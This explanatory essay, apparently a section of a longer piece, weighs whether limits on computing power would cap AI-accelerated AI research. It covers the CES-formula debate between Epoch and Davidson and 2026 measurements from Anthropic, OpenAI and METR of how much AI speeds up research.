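The interviewers spoke to only five people, all from their own professional networks, and Forethought thinks these five expect faster progress than most of their colleagues do. The copies in the scenario were also no more capable than the people they replaced. Superintelligent researchers might design much better experiments, so the answers are weaker evidence about their effect than about the effect of copying top human researchers.

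### A ceiling borrowed from factories

The research group Epoch AI has used an economic formula to argue that computing power would soon halt such a speed-up. It is the kind of formula Jones uses, with only two inputs. If L is the amount of mental work and K the amount of computing power, both set to 1 today, the pace of progress is

(½ L^ρ + ½ K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

ρ (rho) corresponds to Jones's θ. If K stays at 1 and L grows without limit, the pace approaches 2^(−1/ρ) for any ρ below zero. Nobody had measured ρ for AI research, so Epoch cited a study that estimated it at about −0.4 for American manufacturing. At that value, an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could make AI progress just under six times as fast as today.

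| ρ | 10 times the mental work | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |

Tom Davidson of Forethought reconstructed the sixfold figure from Epoch's argument, but he rejects it in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). A software intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves its own programs faster and faster without needing more chips. Davidson gives several reasons to think that ρ is closer to zero in AI research than in factories.

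In factory studies, the ratio of labor to equipment often varies by only a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion might change it a thousandfold or more. This is a good reason to distrust the −0.4 estimate, but the true limit could be lower as well as higher.

Davidson also notes that long-run estimates of ρ tend to be closer to zero, since firms eventually reorganize to suit the workers and machines they have. Fast-thinking AIs might reorganize a laboratory in days. In an extreme case, they could do an experiment's calculations in their heads, using no additional computing power. He admits this is impractical. It also wouldn't avoid the bottleneck, because the AIs themselves would be running on computers.

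The factory studies count workers but do not measure the effect of making them smarter. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers compared a company whose staff all matched its median researcher with one whose staff all matched its best. Their median guess was that the second company would make progress six times as fast. That is hard to reconcile with a ceiling of about six for unlimited superintelligence. But the survey covered only eight people, all with an interest in the value of talent.

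Davidson's strongest argument is that researchers can reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If they find a way to train an equally good model with half the computing power, they can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. The formula holds K fixed, but the number of experiments would grow. Biologists have no real equivalent, because a better theory of mice doesn't give them more mice to experiment on.

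A skeptic might argue that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter, and those models keep growing. Davidson answers that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of computing power for ten years, so companies have been able to run fewer such experiments, yet progress has not slowed. But the number of researchers also grew over that period, which may have made up for the loss. One commenter also pointed out that a single company with a growing budget could have kept running as many large experiments, and Davidson said he was not confident about the trend.

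Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, added a historical argument. The computing power available for AI experiments grew about a hundred-millionfold in 13 years, while the mental work grew perhaps a thousand- to ten-thousandfold. If computers could do little to make up for a shortage of people, that shortage should have become severe and companies should have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on computers, but the share has not shrunk. Davidson found this convincing against the simple formula, though not against one that counts only large experiments.

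Greenblatt also imagined a company with OpenAI's computers but a staff of aliens who think ten times slower, the best of them only as good as OpenAI's median employee. This company would probably progress about ten times slower. It would then be a strange coincidence if faster and better thinking stopped helping at exactly the level of today's staff. A skeptic could answer that the aliens would have more computing power than they could use, whereas real researchers keep asking for more, which suggests that computing power already limits them.

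Even if these arguments are right, some experiments must still run one after another. If each idea depends on the result of a week-long training run, a company can complete only 52 rounds a year. Davidson accepts that this bottleneck will apply to some extent but does not expect it to prevent a tenfold speed-up.

Davidson concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, and that the exact value hardly matters at first. The table only partly supports him. The two values give almost the same result with ten times the mental work, but their results differ threefold with a thousand times. The interviews don't settle the value either. For 900 times the mental work, the formula gives a speed-up of about five at −0.4 and ten at −0.2, both well within the researchers' range. Davidson cautiously forecasts a 10 to 40 percent chance that better software will do as much within a year as a 100,000-fold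 increase in computing power.

### What Anthropic has measured

By 2026 AI companies could compare such forecasts with their own experience. Anthropic reports that its engineers added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that by May Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) reports that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, but did none of it entirely alone.

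To get these numbers, Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude worked out how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much of it AI had done, so Claude was grading its own contribution. The rise since February is more informative than the exact level, provided the raters applied the same standard throughout.

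Claude does best when somebody else has set the goal. In one standard test, Anthropic asks a model to make a small training program run faster. Claude made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

In another project, Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do in a week of work. The agents closed 97 percent of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed all the experiments themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The solution did not work as well on full-sized models, which is the risk of small experiments that Forethought's interviewees had described.

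### How much faster research became

None of these figures measures progress itself. The most direct public estimate is in Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

OpenAI has described a similar gap. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports the company's statement that its AI agents now do three days' work for every day worked by its human researchers. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that researchers are writing more code and running more experiments, but that overall progress is unlikely to rise as fast as the amount of code or the number of experiments.

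Kwa (2026), a researcher at the testing organization METR, estimated how much more code should speed up progress. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and code and other work each contribute in proportion to that time, eight times as much code makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. Progress also depends on computing power, which better researchers do not increase. Using a formula from Greenblatt in which progress rises with the 0.55th power of researchers' productivity, Kwa gets an overall speed-up of 1.77. That is consistent with Anthropic's statement that it had not reached a speed-up of 2. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

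The result hardly depends on how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work. In Kwa's calculations, researchers become about 2.75 times as productive if code is a poor substitute and 2.9 times if it is a good one. Which code AI speeds up matters more. If AI helps much less with the most important code, researchers become only 2.3 to 2.7 times as productive, which would make progress 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast.

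Much of the new code may also be worth little. In an earlier METR trial, programmers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Kwa's colleagues now generate many things they would never have written by hand, such as a program that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another. Anthropic itself warns that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain.

Asking researchers is no more reliable. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research staff was that AI let them produce four times as much. Programmers in METR's trial believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. METR (2026) also criticized a staff survey used in an earlier Anthropic risk report as weak evidence because of its small sample and framing.

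Even if the staff were right, experts disagree about how much faster progress would be. In its April report on a new model, Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take about a 40-fold productivity gain, roughly ten times the gain it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) replies that it would take only about a fivefold gain, and puts the figure at about eightfold in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The last column of the table assumes that progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' productivity.

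| Estimate | Gain in productivity needed to double progress | Progress if researchers are 4 times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa, using Greenblatt's formula | 3.5 times | 2.1 times as fast |
| Redwood Research | 5 times | 1.8 times as fast |
| AI Futures Project | 8 times | 1.6 times as fast |
| Anthropic | 40 times | 1.3 times as fast |

Eight times the code has brought less than twice the progress, so writing code was never the only thing holding AI research back, though this doesn't show that computing power is the limit now. Anthropic says its engineers cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, and that its staff have many more ideas than they can pursue. Superintelligent researchers could close that part of the gap by reviewing the code and ranking the ideas, but they would still have to wait for training runs.

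Outsiders cannot yet tell how large each part is. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), from Georgetown University's CSET, concludes that the existing evidence is not good enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that nearly all of it depends on what companies choose to publish. It would be more useful to know how much computing power a company needs to reach a fixed level of performance, and how fast that amount falls as AI does more of the research.

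The same number of AI researchers should produce less progress in other sciences than in AI research. Kwa notes that the computing power for AI research is tripling every year, which by Greenblatt's formula adds as much to progress each year as making researchers 2.5 times as productive. Biologists do not get three times as many laboratory animals or trial volunteers every year.
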